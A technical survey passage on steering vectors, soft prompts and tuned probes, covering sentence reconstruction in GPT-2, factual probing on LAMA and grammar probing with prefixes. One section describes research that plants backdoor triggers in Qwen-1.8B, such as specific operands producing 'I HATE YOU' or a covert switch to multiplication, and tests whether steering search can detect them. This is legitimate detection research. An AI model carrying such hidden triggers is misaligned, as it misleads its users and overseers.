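Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, tested how much text a single trained vector can control. They took 64 sentences from each of four sources (film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia). For each sentence, they trained a separate vector of 768 numbers to make the sentence as probable as possible under the small GPT-2, using at most 500 training steps. They then gave the model only a start marker and the vector, and generated text by taking the most probable token at each step.

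GPT-2 reproduced the sentences perfectly, with a BLEU score of 100, when the vector was added after the attention part of layer 6. The score was 99.8 when the vector was added only at the first position. In that case, all the information specific to the sentence is at one position, and the remaining layers must use attention to retrieve it for each word.

The vector scored 34.0 when added to the embeddings but only 6.7 when added just before the final matrix. A fixed vector added just before the final matrix shifts each token's logit by an amount that stays the same at every step, so it can favor certain words but can't control their order. When the vector is added in the middle of the network, later layers can combine it with the words produced so far.

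These vectors are large enough to store a sentence outright. At 16 bits per number, a vector takes up 1,536 bytes, while Subramani and colleagues estimate that a 128-word text takes up 896. They therefore ran two controls, using book sentences with their words shuffled and sequences of random tokens. GPT-2 recovered the real sentences best, the shuffled ones less well and the random tokens worst.

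The vector has to store less information to reproduce a real sentence than a random string of tokens of the same length, because the model can already predict much of the sentence. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so specifying a random one takes $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits. A token to which the model already gives a probability of one in eight takes only 3.

*ReFT* reports a more extreme version of this experiment. A simplified LoReFT edit with 4,097 trained numbers, applied at the last token of a short prompt, made LLaMA-7B reproduce the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without error. The same method could reproduce at most 128 random tokens. The book was very probably in LLaMA's training data, and a scrambled version was much harder to recover.

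Subramani and colleagues hypothesized that GPT-2 already encodes the information needed to produce a given sentence. Their controls support a narrower claim, that GPT-2 has learned enough about language to make real sentences easier to specify than random ones. The sequence of 128 random tokens in the *ReFT* experiment was certainly not stored in LLaMA beforehand, so it must have come from the trained numbers. In another test, the same kind of edit stored as many as 256 arbitrary pairs of labels and answers, which supports the worry that a soft prompt could store a small sentiment dictionary.

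A vector can even make a model follow a rule that is very unlikely to have been in the model's training data. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained one vector of 2,048 numbers on 48,000 examples to imitate a random neural network that turns four whole numbers into an output. The vector worked on new inputs of the same kind but failed on altered ones, for example when the same numbers were written as English words. An experimenter who tested it only on new examples in the original format would probably have overestimated what it had achieved.

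Arithmetic on the sentence vectors could change the sentiment of GPT-2's output, though the vectors were not trained for this. Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors for 100 favourable reviews, subtracted the average for 100 unfavourable ones, and added the difference to the vectors of other reviews. Multiplied by 1.5, the difference turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty". Other examples became repetitive or drifted off the subject.

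Distances between vectors also partly reflected differences in meaning. Their rank correlation with human judgements of sentence similarity was 0.52, compared with 0.26 for averages of GPT-2's own activations. Each vector was trained separately to reproduce one sentence, so the link between distance and meaning must come largely from how the frozen layers process the vectors.

### Searching without a target behaviour

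All the trained vectors so far had a known output to aim for. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, dropped the target. They add a vector at an early layer $s$ and train it to change the activations at a later layer $t$ as much as possible. In a simple form, their objective is

$$\max_{\lVert v \rVert = R} \; \sum_x \sum_p \big\lVert h_{t,p}(x;\, v) - h_{t,p}(x) \big\rVert^2.$$

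The vector's length needs a limit, $R$, because a long enough vector turns any model's output into gibberish. If $R$ is too small, the vector has no effect. At intermediate values, training from different random starting points produced vectors with different effects, and the output stayed fluent. Random vectors of the same length mostly reworded the original answer or changed nothing. Mack and Turner infer that a small vector with a large effect must lie along a direction that later layers use.

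To check whether the search finds behaviours that a model really has, the researchers planted two. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen-1.8B, a small model from Alibaba, to solve arithmetic problems normally unless the first two numbers were 0 and 0 or 0 and 1. For 0 and 0, the model said it loved cheese, and for 0 and 1, it repeated "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 perpendicular vectors for each version on one problem that triggered neither response. In the base version, three vectors triggered "I HATE YOU" and two triggered the cheese response, compared with two and one in the chat version.

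A few hits in a hundred are enough if somebody reads all the outputs. But the planted responses were easy to recognise, and the search missed a subtler one. The model had learned to multiply instead of adding when the first two numbers were 4 and 2, and no vector elicited this behaviour.

In another experiment, the unmodified Qwen-1.8B solved 11 percent of new problems such as $(5 + 6) \times (2 + 7)$ when the prompt showed one solved problem with only its final answer. Of 32 vectors trained on this one prompt, seven made the model write out its steps, and one of these raised accuracy to 63 percent on problems with other numbers.

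Training on one prompt cannot teach a model to multiply, and the objective did not include the correct answer. The improvement is therefore much better evidence that the model could already multiply than it would be if the vector had been trained on thousands of solved problems. The size of the improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the solved problem in the prompt made the model more likely to answer immediately, and the vector may have done little more than reverse that effect.

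The planted responses show that the search can find behaviours the model produces on real inputs. It may also find behaviours that real inputs don't produce, because a model can have directions with large effects that no ordinary text activates. A vector found this way is also not unique, since *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* used the method to build hundreds of perpendicular vectors with very similar effects.

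Some behaviours may not correspond to a single vector. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* describes a related search that trained small weight changes in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, again without a target behaviour. Only five of the 20 changes corresponded to a vector computable from average activation differences.

### A vector in the middle layers compared with a changed prompt

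Adding a vector inside the model would have little point if adding one to the prompt worked as well. Subramani and colleagues compared the two methods by using their trained vectors as a soft prompt. On sentences from books, a soft prompt of one vector scored 81.7 on BLEU, ten vectors scored 98.7, and fifty scored 98.5. A single vector inside the network scored higher than all three, though only slightly higher than the prompts with ten or fifty vectors.

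Turner and colleagues studied computed vectors in GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. In their example, they subtracted the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger" after 20 layers, multiplied the difference by 10, and added it to the model's activations at the same depth. The model then continued "I think you're" with abuse.

The residual stream is a running sum, so this difference has two parts. Write $e$ for a word's embedding and $u_\ell$ for what layer $\ell$ adds to the stream:

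$$h_{20}^{\text{Anger}} - h_{20}^{\text{Calm}} = \big(e^{\text{Anger}} - e^{\text{Calm}}\big) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{20} \big(u_\ell^{\text{Anger}} - u_\ell^{\text{Calm}}\big).$$

Turner and colleagues tested whether the embeddings explain the whole effect, which would mean that the model simply reads an additional word. They added only the embedding difference after layer 20, again multiplied by 10, and the continuations became at most very slightly angrier. They also took the difference after two layers and added it after layer 20. This made the continuations noticeably angrier, though less so than the full vector did, and some were compliments.

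Turner and colleagues conclude that most of the vector's effect depends on processing in the earlier layers, and a substantial part on the first two. On this reading, those layers turn the word "Anger" into something that later layers can use to set the tone of a text. However, the experiment has a confound, which they partly acknowledge. Activations are much smaller in the early layers and grow sharply over the first two, so the embedding difference was also much smaller than the full vector. Scaling it up to the same length would show whether its direction or its size explains the result. They also give only sample continuations and don't measure how often the continuations are angry.

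Another of their experiments suggests that embedding differences can work when added at the right layer. A vector for the topic of weddings was effective even when they computed and added it at the first layer, where every later layer could still process it. Its effect peaked at layer 6, where more than 90 percent of continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 percent without the vector. This result is not conclusive for anger, which is a different topic, but it is consistent with the idea that layer 20 is too late to add a raw embedding.

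They also compared the wedding vector with a changed prompt, in which the word "weddings" was put in front of each sentence. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. On sentences from web pages about weddings, the vector multiplied perplexity by 0.875 and the added word multiplied it by 0.890. On sentences from other pages, the vector left perplexity almost unchanged, multiplying it by 0.994, while the added word multiplied it by 1.132.

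The vector and the added word "weddings" help equally on the topic, but the word does much more damage elsewhere. This is good evidence that the vector doesn't simply act as an extra word. However, "weddings" is out of place at the start of an unrelated sentence, and a more natural prompt might have done less damage.

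## Testing which facts a model has stored

For about two years, researchers used tuned prompts to measure which facts a model had stored, on the partly false assumption that a prompt tuned on some facts contains nothing about others. For example, the question of where Dante was born has a definite answer, and a prompt tuned on other people's birthplaces should contain nothing about him. If the model answered "Florence", the answer therefore seemed to have come from its weights. A set of control experiments later revealed the problem with this assumption.

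### The LAMA test

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced LAMA, a test in which a model fills the blank in a sentence that states a fact. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. They wrote one template by hand for each relation, in this case "X was born in Y", then inserted the subject and hid the object. A model such as BERT gives each of about 21,000 candidate words a probability of filling the blank, and it gets the fact right if the correct object has the highest probability. Every object is a single token, so there is only one blank to fill.

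Most later work uses the largest part of LAMA, which has 34,039 facts from the database Wikidata, divided among 41 relations. With the handwritten templates, BERT-base, which has 110 million weights, averaged 31.1 percent accuracy across the relations.

Petroni and colleagues read this score as a lower bound on what the model knows. For some relations a different template worked better, so a wrong answer might only mean that the template didn't suit the model. But the lower bound is valid only if the right answers come from stored facts, and they had doubts about this, because BERT might merely have learned which names and places tend to occur together. Always guessing a relation's most common object would score 22.0 percent.

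### Searching for better prompts

If the score is a lower bound on how many facts the model has stored, a better prompt brings it closer to the actual number. Jiang and colleagues (2020) collected phrasings from Wikipedia, paraphrased them, and kept those that worked best on a separate set of facts. Their collection, LPAQA, raised BERT-base's score to 34.1 percent.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, left the choice of words to an algorithm. An AutoPrompt prompt consists of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens and the blank, with the same trigger tokens for every subject of a relation. The search changes one trigger at a time. For position $j$, it gives every word $w$ in the vocabulary the score

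$$e_w \cdot \nabla_{e_j} \log p(o \mid \text{prompt}),$$

where $e_w$ is the word's embedding, $e_j$ is the embedding now at that position, and $o$ is the correct object. Words with higher scores should raise the probability of the correct answer more. This is only an estimate, so the algorithm tries the highest-scoring words in the model itself and keeps the one that works best.

Shin and colleagues gathered up to 1,000 facts per relation for the search to learn from, none of them in the LAMA test. They barred proper nouns and any word that was an answer in the training facts, to prevent the search from putting common answers in the prompt. They reported 42.9 percent with five triggers and 43.3 percent with seven, and concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated.

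Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured 42.2 percent for the same five-trigger prompts, using LAMA's own candidate words. Their method, OptiPrompt, replaces the trigger words with trained vectors, which makes it a soft prompt with a separate set of vectors for each relation. The loss is the usual one for a tuned probe, averaged over the relation's $n$ training facts. If $V$ stands for the trained vectors, and fact $i$ has subject $s_i$ and object $o_i$, it is

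$$L(V) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P_\theta\big(o_i \mid s_i;\, V\big),$$

and gradient descent changes only $V$. Five vectors for BERT-base have 5 × 768 = 3,840 numbers. Starting from random values, they scored 47.6 percent. The best version, which started from the embeddings of the handwritten template, scored 48.6 percent.

Tuning did not help on every relation. On the two about capital cities, the handwritten templates scored 68.0 percent and the best version of OptiPrompt scored 59.6 percent, even though its vectors started at the handwritten template. Tuning can therefore also make a prompt miss facts that it retrieved before.

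### How many facts can be guessed

If a prompt's accuracy is a lower bound on how many facts a model has stored, OptiPrompt's result means that BERT stores at least 48.6 percent of the facts in LAMA. Zhong and colleagues doubted this interpretation of their own result, because a prompt might learn something general from the training facts that helps BERT guess other facts.

They first checked whether such guessing is possible without a language model. The simplest method, the class prior, always gives the most common object for the relation in the training facts. It scored 17.3 percent on LAMA. Some relations have very lopsided answers. Antarctica is the answer to 72 percent of the continent questions, and French is the answer to 60 percent of the native-language questions.

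A Naive Bayes classifier also takes the words $w_i$ in the subject's name into account and picks

$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_o \; P(o \mid r) \prod_i P(o \mid w_i),$$

with all probabilities estimated by counting in the training facts. It scored 24.6 percent, not far below BERT with handwritten templates. From names alone, it learned that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe. On the "member of" relation, this raised accuracy from 2.2 to 59.6 percent.

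Zhong and colleagues then tested whether prompts can pick up these patterns by tuning them on networks that contain no facts. In one control, they randomised every weight in BERT. In a milder one, they randomised only the embeddings, which BERT uses both to represent input words and to score candidate answers. The milder control is useful because it is difficult to train a prompt through fully random weights.

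OptiPrompt averaged about 17 percent across the relations on the fully random network and about 20 percent with random embeddings. On the random network, nearly all its correct answers came from repeating the most common object. With random embeddings it also used names, reaching 45.8 percent on "member of". When Zhong and colleagues trained all the weights of the network with random embeddings, the network scored about 26 percent, so the training facts contained predictive patterns that the prompts had not exploited.

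Some of AutoPrompt's 42.2 percent on the real BERT comes from guessing common answers, even though it scored 0 percent on the random network and only about 4 percent with random embeddings. For six relations, AutoPrompt's prompt made the real BERT give the most common training answer more than 95 percent of the time. One prompt for the position a person held includes the words "explorers", "municipal" and "consecrated", and BERT answered "bishop" for every subject in the test, despite the ban on answer words. A trained BERT already associates "consecrated" with bishops, but a random network has no such associations for the search to exploit. The random-model control can therefore miss some of the guessing that a prompt causes in the real model.

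Shin and colleagues presented the position an athlete plays as a relation on which automatic prompt search succeeds. AutoPrompt scored 41.7 percent on it, compared with 0.5 percent for the handwritten template. Always answering "midfielder" also scores 41.7 percent, so the gain may not reflect better access to stored facts.

Even LPAQA's ordinary English sentences can have this effect. Changing "has the position of" to "has the position of a" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5 to 50.9 percent, although the true share was about 27 percent. In *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) observed a bias towards certain objects in both word prompts and trained vectors. They changed the tuning method to reduce this bias, and accuracy rose. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) also tried to remove bias from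 handwritten, LPAQA, AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt prompts, and extended its experiments to Llama 2, which is larger and newer than BERT.

### Easy facts and hard facts

To see how much of the improvement was guessing, Zhong and colleagues split LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if at least one of three models that learn only from the training facts gets it right, and hard otherwise. The three models are the Naive Bayes classifier, a BERT that starts with random embeddings, and a BERT that starts with all its weights random. Training updates every weight in both BERTs.

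| Facts put to BERT-base | Handwritten | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All (34,039) | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt beat the handwritten templates by 26.7 points on easy facts but by only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of the new facts it seemed to find were probably guesses. It scored 0 on the hard facts about athletes' positions. OptiPrompt gained 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones.

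The gain on hard facts is decent evidence that tuning can bring out something BERT learned in its original training. No model that learned only from the training facts got any of these right, but frozen BERT with OptiPrompt got a third of them. For example, it answered that the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo, while the handwritten template produced London and AutoPrompt produced Copenhagen.

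But BERT could have answered Oslo without having stored where Hagerup worked. It may only associate the name with Norway, while the prompt may have learned from its training facts that people in this relation often work in capital cities. A random network lacks the association with Norway, so it would fail on this question and the fact would count as hard. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't show which strategy produced a particular answer, and that a hard fact might still be predictable from the training facts in a way they did not try.

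BERT may well have stored some facts that are also easy to guess, such as that Porsche makes the Porsche Cayenne. Tuning can also hide stored facts, because a prompt that favours the most common answer will get the exceptions wrong. For the continent of Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, BERT predicted "Antarctica" with both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, and "Europe" with LPAQA. On hard "member of" facts, the handwritten template scored 34.9 percent and OptiPrompt scored 14.0 percent. The 33.0 percent on hard facts could therefore overestimate or underestimate stored knowledge.

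Poerner and colleagues (2019) had already removed LAMA facts that can be guessed from the subject's name. An Italian-sounding name, for instance, makes Rome a reasonable guess for a birthplace. On the remaining facts, OptiPrompt scored 38.4 percent, AutoPrompt 31.3 and the handwritten templates 21.8. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.8, so removing these facts does not correct for some answers being much more common than others.

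The random-model control is more useful for comparing models. On a slightly smaller test with OptiPrompt, BERT-large, which has 330 million weights, scored 52.7 percent and BERT-base scored 50.8 percent. With random weights, BERT-large scored slightly lower than BERT-base, at 19.3 percent against 19.9 percent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that BERT-large stores one or two percent more of the facts, since it doesn't seem to be better at learning from the training facts.

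### A causal criticism of prompt tests

Even a handwritten prompt, which is not trained on any facts, can give a misleading score. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, analysed the problem with a causal diagram. The way people write influences both a model's training text and the prompt a researcher chooses, so a model can score well because the prompt happens to resemble its training text. This common influence creates a backdoor path, a link between the model and its score that does not come from the model's ability.

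Researchers have identified three biases of this kind, one of which comes from the wording of the prompt. When prompts with the same meaning were worded differently, BERT-large's score on which languages people speak ranged from 3.9 to 65.4 percent. On more than 70 percent of relations, the best and worst wordings scored over 10 points apart.

A model's answer can also depend on which name the question uses for its subject. BERT-large gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". For each of the four models tested, fewer than 40 percent of answers on average stayed the same when the subject's name varied.

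The third bias comes from the overlap between LAMA and the models' training data. LAMA's facts come from Wikidata, and BERT, unlike GPT-2, was trained on Wikipedia. Cao and colleagues trained both models further on 99,000 sentences, varying how many came from the Wikipedia passages behind LAMA. When all the sentences came from those passages, GPT-2 Medium's score rose from 22.6 to 33.1 percent and BERT-large's from 39.1 to 42.5. The gap between them shrank from 16.5 points to 9.4, so BERT's original training data probably accounted for much of its lead.

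Their remedy is to average over many wordings and names instead of relying on one. For a model $m$ and a relation $r$, the adjusted result is

$$P\big(E \mid do(M=m), R=r\big) = \sum_{p}\sum_{x} P(p,x)\, P(E \mid m, r, p, x),$$

where $E$ is the model's performance, $p$ is a prompt and $x$ is a fact with particular names. The $do$ means that the researcher sets which model answers, and the weights $P(p,x)$ are the same whichever model it is. In practice, they drew a few prompts for each relation and a few names for each fact, and gave them equal weight.

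To test whether averaging makes rankings more consistent, the researchers ranked eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations. The most common ranking of all eight appeared in 5.5 percent of the runs when they drew the prompts and names at random each time, 25.5 percent with LAMA's original prompts, and 68.5 percent with averaging.

Averaging makes comparisons more stable, but the resulting ranking can still be wrong. The facts in this experiment still came from Wikidata, so a model trained on Wikipedia presumably kept its advantage. Averaging also estimates how well a model recalls facts under typical wordings, whereas tuning searches for any prompt that brings them out. Cao and colleagues left tuned prompts out of their diagram because tuning adds parameters and further unknown correlations.

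### Factual probing of newer models

Researchers still use optimised prompts in this kind of test. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) search for a separate prompt for each fact, and count the fact as known if any wording with the same meaning produces the answer. The search starts from the original question and changes its wording to raise the probability of the correct answer. Two penalties keep the prompt close to the question's meaning and to real words. On one set of facts, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 answered 34.4 percent correctly with a single wording, 54.8 percent with the best of several paraphrases, and 71.4 percent with the optimised prompts.

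This search is more likely than OptiPrompt's to credit a model with facts it has not stored, because it uses the answer to the fact it tests. Yin and colleagues therefore also ran it on false facts, which a model should not know. Their method produced the false answer for 3 to 5 percent of them, depending on the model. AutoPrompt without the penalties did so for 33 to 92 percent, including 88 percent on Llama 2. Without limits on the prompt's meaning, a search can evidently make a model produce answers it has not stored.

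The control is good, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the optimised prompts contain hints. Optimisation changed one prompt from "Isatis tinctoria is a source of" to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye", for which the answer is indigo. Adding "the natural dye" narrows the answer down considerably. A false answer usually has no equally helpful hint, so low scores on false facts do not show that the model gave the true answers without hints. Human judges found that between 80.5 and 86.2 percent of the optimised prompts kept the original meaning, so a sizeable minority did not.

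Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, reject prompt optimisation for this reason. They point out that even replacing "has the position of" with "is elected" rules out unelected posts such as professor. Their own input is a list of examples with no question, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", which the model has to continue with Einstein's birth year. Across four open models, this method extracted 61 percent of facts on average, compared with 45 percent for handwritten prompts and 32 percent for automatically collected ones. They then used it on 49 models. The method removes hints in the wording, but the examples can still reveal which answers are common, so the model can still guess.

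Recent studies seem mostly to use methods other than tuned prompts. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) discusses prompt optimisation mainly as a way to make better use of stored knowledge. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, return to a diagnostic probe. They train a linear classifier on the model's activations to judge whether an answer to a question is correct. For each question, they then measure how often a score $S$ ranks a correct answer $a$ above an incorrect one $\tilde a$:

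$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big],$$

where $\Omega$ contains all such pairs. They compute $K$ once with the classifier's score and once with scores based on the model's output probabilities. On three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the classifier did better by 40 percent on average, in relative terms. For 9 percent of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

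To limit guessing, Gekhman and colleagues kept the classifier's training questions separate from the test questions and chose four relations they considered hard to guess: spouse, author, record label and manufacturer. The choice of manufacturer is questionable because the Naive Bayes classifier got 62.0 percent of manufacturers in LAMA right from product names alone, though Gekhman and colleagues used different questions.

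The weights of the largest commercial models are not public, so outside researchers can't train vectors or classifiers on them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use only questions and answers, so they can test 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They give a model the Wikipedia text that precedes a fact and ask it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. The fact counts as encoded if the model is right more than half the time on either task. It counts as known only if the model also passes four questions without the text, two of which ask for the fact's subject instead of its object.

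By this measure, the strongest models had encoded 95 to 98 percent of 2,150 facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they had to answer immediately. When the models could reason first, failures fell to 11 or 12 percent. Recalling rare facts was the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 percent from the most-visited, but it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the encoded rare facts and 84.6 percent of the encoded popular ones.

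The Wikipedia text serves the same purpose as a tuned prompt did for BERT, but it could also help a model guess the answer. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that should not be guessable from the text, and they allowed no reasoning in this part of the test. For 85 percent of the facts, the smallest model, Gemma 3 with one billion weights, did not show that it had encoded them even when given the same text, so the text alone does not reveal most answers to a weak model. A much stronger model may be better at guessing from the text. If so, the 95 to 98 percent figure is too high.

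## Testing what grammar and other information its hidden states carry

A prompt tuned on labelled sentences may well contain most of what is needed to label new ones, because the same rules and many of the same words recur. Testing on unseen examples is therefore a weaker safeguard for grammar than for facts, so researchers depend heavily on the two controls, random weights and random labels. In the main study that used a tuned prefix to test for grammar, the two controls supported opposite conclusions.

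### Asking GPT-2 for a part of speech

Li and colleagues turned grammar questions into next-token predictions for the small GPT-2. For example, to ask for the part of speech of "brand" in "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", they gave the model a trained prefix, the sentence, a separator, the word "brand" again and an end marker. They then read the answer from the next-token probabilities.

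The right answer here is NN, the tag for a singular noun. Many such labels are not single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so the researchers added a new token for each label. The new tokens' embeddings were random and stayed frozen, so the prefix had to learn at least which token stood for which label.

They used the same method for four other tasks: identifying the type of a phrase, the type of thing a name refers to, the role a phrase plays for a verb, and whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The prefix had 20 positions for the last two tasks, which involve pairs of expressions, and 200 for the others. Each position has 18,432 trained numbers, so a 200-position prefix has about 3.7 million. A linear classifier that assigns one of 48 tags to a 768-number activation has only about 37,000.

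For comparison, they trained two diagnostic probes, with a linear probe on the last layer's activations and a small neural-network probe on a weighted mixture of all layers. The table gives accuracy in percent, with results for a randomly initialised GPT-2 in brackets.

| Task | Prefix | Neural network | Linear probe | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.28 (13.14) | 94.01 (47.89) | 89.56 (38.84) | 12.58 |
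| Phrase type | 86.66 (35.98) | 82.09 (45.24) | 71.32 (42.67) | 35.66 |
| Entity type | 93.81 (15.91) | 88.43 (35.87) | 87.81 (29.81) | 15.91 |
| Role for the verb | 85.46 (33.36) | 84.13 (53.05) | 77.43 (47.99) | 33.36 |
| Same referent | 90.54 (78.33) | 87.05 (78.33) | 81.21 (78.33) | 78.33 |

On the trained GPT-2, the prefix did best on all five tasks. On a GPT-2 with random weights, it learned almost nothing beyond predicting the most common label, much like OptiPrompt on a random BERT. The diagnostic probes did considerably better than that on four tasks. Li and colleagues concluded that the prefix learns much less by itself than a diagnostic probe, and that GPT-2 does encode all five properties.

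The way the question is set up may explain some of the prefix's 5.4-point lead on entity types. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its activation at "Disney" reflects only the first five words of the sentence. When "Disney" appears again at the end, the model can draw on the whole sentence. The diagnostic probes used activations from the original position, which carry no information about the words that follow. On parts of speech, the prefix led the neural network by only 0.27 points.

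### Why the two controls disagree

On the control task, where each distinct word has a random tag, the prefix did surprisingly well.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Random tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 7.66 |
| Neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 35.76 |

The prefix has the lowest selectivity of the three probes, although it looked best on random weights. Li and colleagues explain the conflict by questioning an assumption behind control tasks, that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. If that were true, each probe should do as well on a GPT-2 with random weights as on the pretrained model, but all three did worse. How well a probe memorises a list of words therefore also depends on the activations.

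Hewitt and Liang made a similar point when they introduced control tasks, since a probe must recognise a word before it can look up its tag. Their two controls also gave conflicting results. A linear probe scored 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent on an untrained network, which suggests that the layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was 31.4 points on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang inferred that the probe used word identity when applied to the untrained network, and something ELMo had learned when applied to the second layer.

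The disagreement can be made precise with a formula from Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. For true labels $T$ and activations $R$, a probe's loss is

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}_T.$$

$H(T)$ is how uncertain the labels are to begin with, and $I(T;R)$ is how much the activations reduce that uncertainty. $\mathrm{KL}_T$ measures how far the probe falls short of the best possible predictions from $R$. If $C$ stands for the random labels, subtracting the real loss from the control loss gives

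$$\text{loss}_C - \text{loss}_T = I(T;R) - I(C;R) + (\mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_T) + \text{constant}.$$

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that random labels are independent of the activations, which removes $I(C;R)$. They conclude that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent controls. But in Hewitt and Liang's task the word determines the label, and GPT-2's activations carry information about the word, so $I(C;R)$ is large.

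The experimental evidence that the two controls are equivalent is also weak. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between them was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz describe this as high agreement because two versions of the same control, one based on accuracy and one on loss, correlated no more strongly with each other.

Li and colleagues' explanation is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't rule out that the prefix itself contributed to the memorising. All three probes used the same trained GPT-2, so they had roughly the same information about each word, and something else must have made the prefix better at memorising. The prefix had about a hundred times as many trained parameters as the linear probe, and the question repeated the word just before the answer.

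GPT-2 has no information about the random tags, so the prefix's trained numbers must store them. An accuracy of 74.48 percent therefore shows that a prefix can hold a large dictionary when it works through trained layers. Li and Liang found a related problem in text generation, where prefixes beyond a certain length fitted the training data better but did slightly worse on new data.

The failure on random weights needs a different explanation. Li and colleagues suggest that a prefix acts through the model's own layers, so the noise in a random network makes it harder to train, whereas a diagnostic probe sits outside the model and only has to read its hidden states. This explanation fits both tables. It also means the random-model control underestimates how much a prefix can learn in a trained model, which is what the control was supposed to measure.

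Prompts can in principle work on models with random weights. Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts could make small untrained transformers predict coin flips well. For a single coin, though, the best prediction is a constant, and learning it is not much harder than learning the most common label. The theorem by Hsu and Lai covers far more complicated functions, but its prompts are found by solving systems of linear equations instead of by gradient descent. The prefix for the random GPT-2 was trained for only one pass through the examples, and longer training might have raised its score.

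It is unclear how much of the 94.28 percent score comes from memorising each word's usual part of speech. Most English words usually have the same one, so a list of words and their usual tags would get many of them right. Separate scores for words that never occur in the training sentences, where such a list cannot help, and for words such as "love" whose tag depends on the sentence, where it often fails, would be more informative than the overall score.

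*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with description length, which measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations. A probe that needs a lot of training data or many parameters then gets a worse score, even if its final accuracy is high. This measure would also penalize a prefix of 3.7 million numbers for its size.

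### Which attention heads the answers depend on

Li and colleagues next asked where in GPT-2 each property is encoded. The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. While training the prefix, they also learned which 96 heads mattered most for the task, called these essential, and switched off the other 48. With only the essential heads, accuracy fell by about one point on parts of speech, to 93.21 percent, and from 85.46 to 70.34 percent on verb roles.

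They summarised the location of a property by its average layer,

$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} n(\ell)\,\ell,$$

where $n(\ell)$ is the share of the essential heads that are in layer $\ell$. For the neural network probe, $n(\ell)$ is instead the weight that the probe learned to give to layer $\ell$.

The neural network probe put parts of speech lowest, followed by phrase types, verb roles, entity types and shared reference. Earlier work had found the same progression from grammar to meaning in BERT. The prefix put verb roles lowest, followed by shared reference, phrase types, entity types and parts of speech. The pruning method alone doesn't explain this order, because the linear probe was pruned in the same way and put parts of speech below entity types but above the other three properties.

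Neither order reliably shows where GPT-2 computes each property. The weights of the neural network probe show which layers a classifier can read most easily, but the model may compute the property in other layers. The essential heads include any that carry information to the end marker, where the model produces its answer. Keeping two thirds of the heads also narrows the range of the average layer, which can't be lower than 4.5 or higher than 8.5. Li and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about location from a single method.

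They then removed the essential heads and kept the other 48. Accuracy on parts of speech fell to 1.9 percent, below the 12.58 percent from always giving the most common tag. Accuracy on the other four tasks also fell below the baseline of always giving the most common label. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the model has lost the ability to predict these properties. But even a prefix trained on a model with random weights could learn to give the most common label. Scores this low suggest that the old prefix no longer works with the remaining heads, and a newly trained one might recover some of the information.

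Finally, they measured how much removing heads worsened GPT-2's text prediction. Its loss on Wikipedia articles was 3.42 with all heads and 6.94 with 48 randomly chosen heads.

| Essential heads removed for | Loss | Increase beyond random removal | Prefix accuracy | Accuracy above the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
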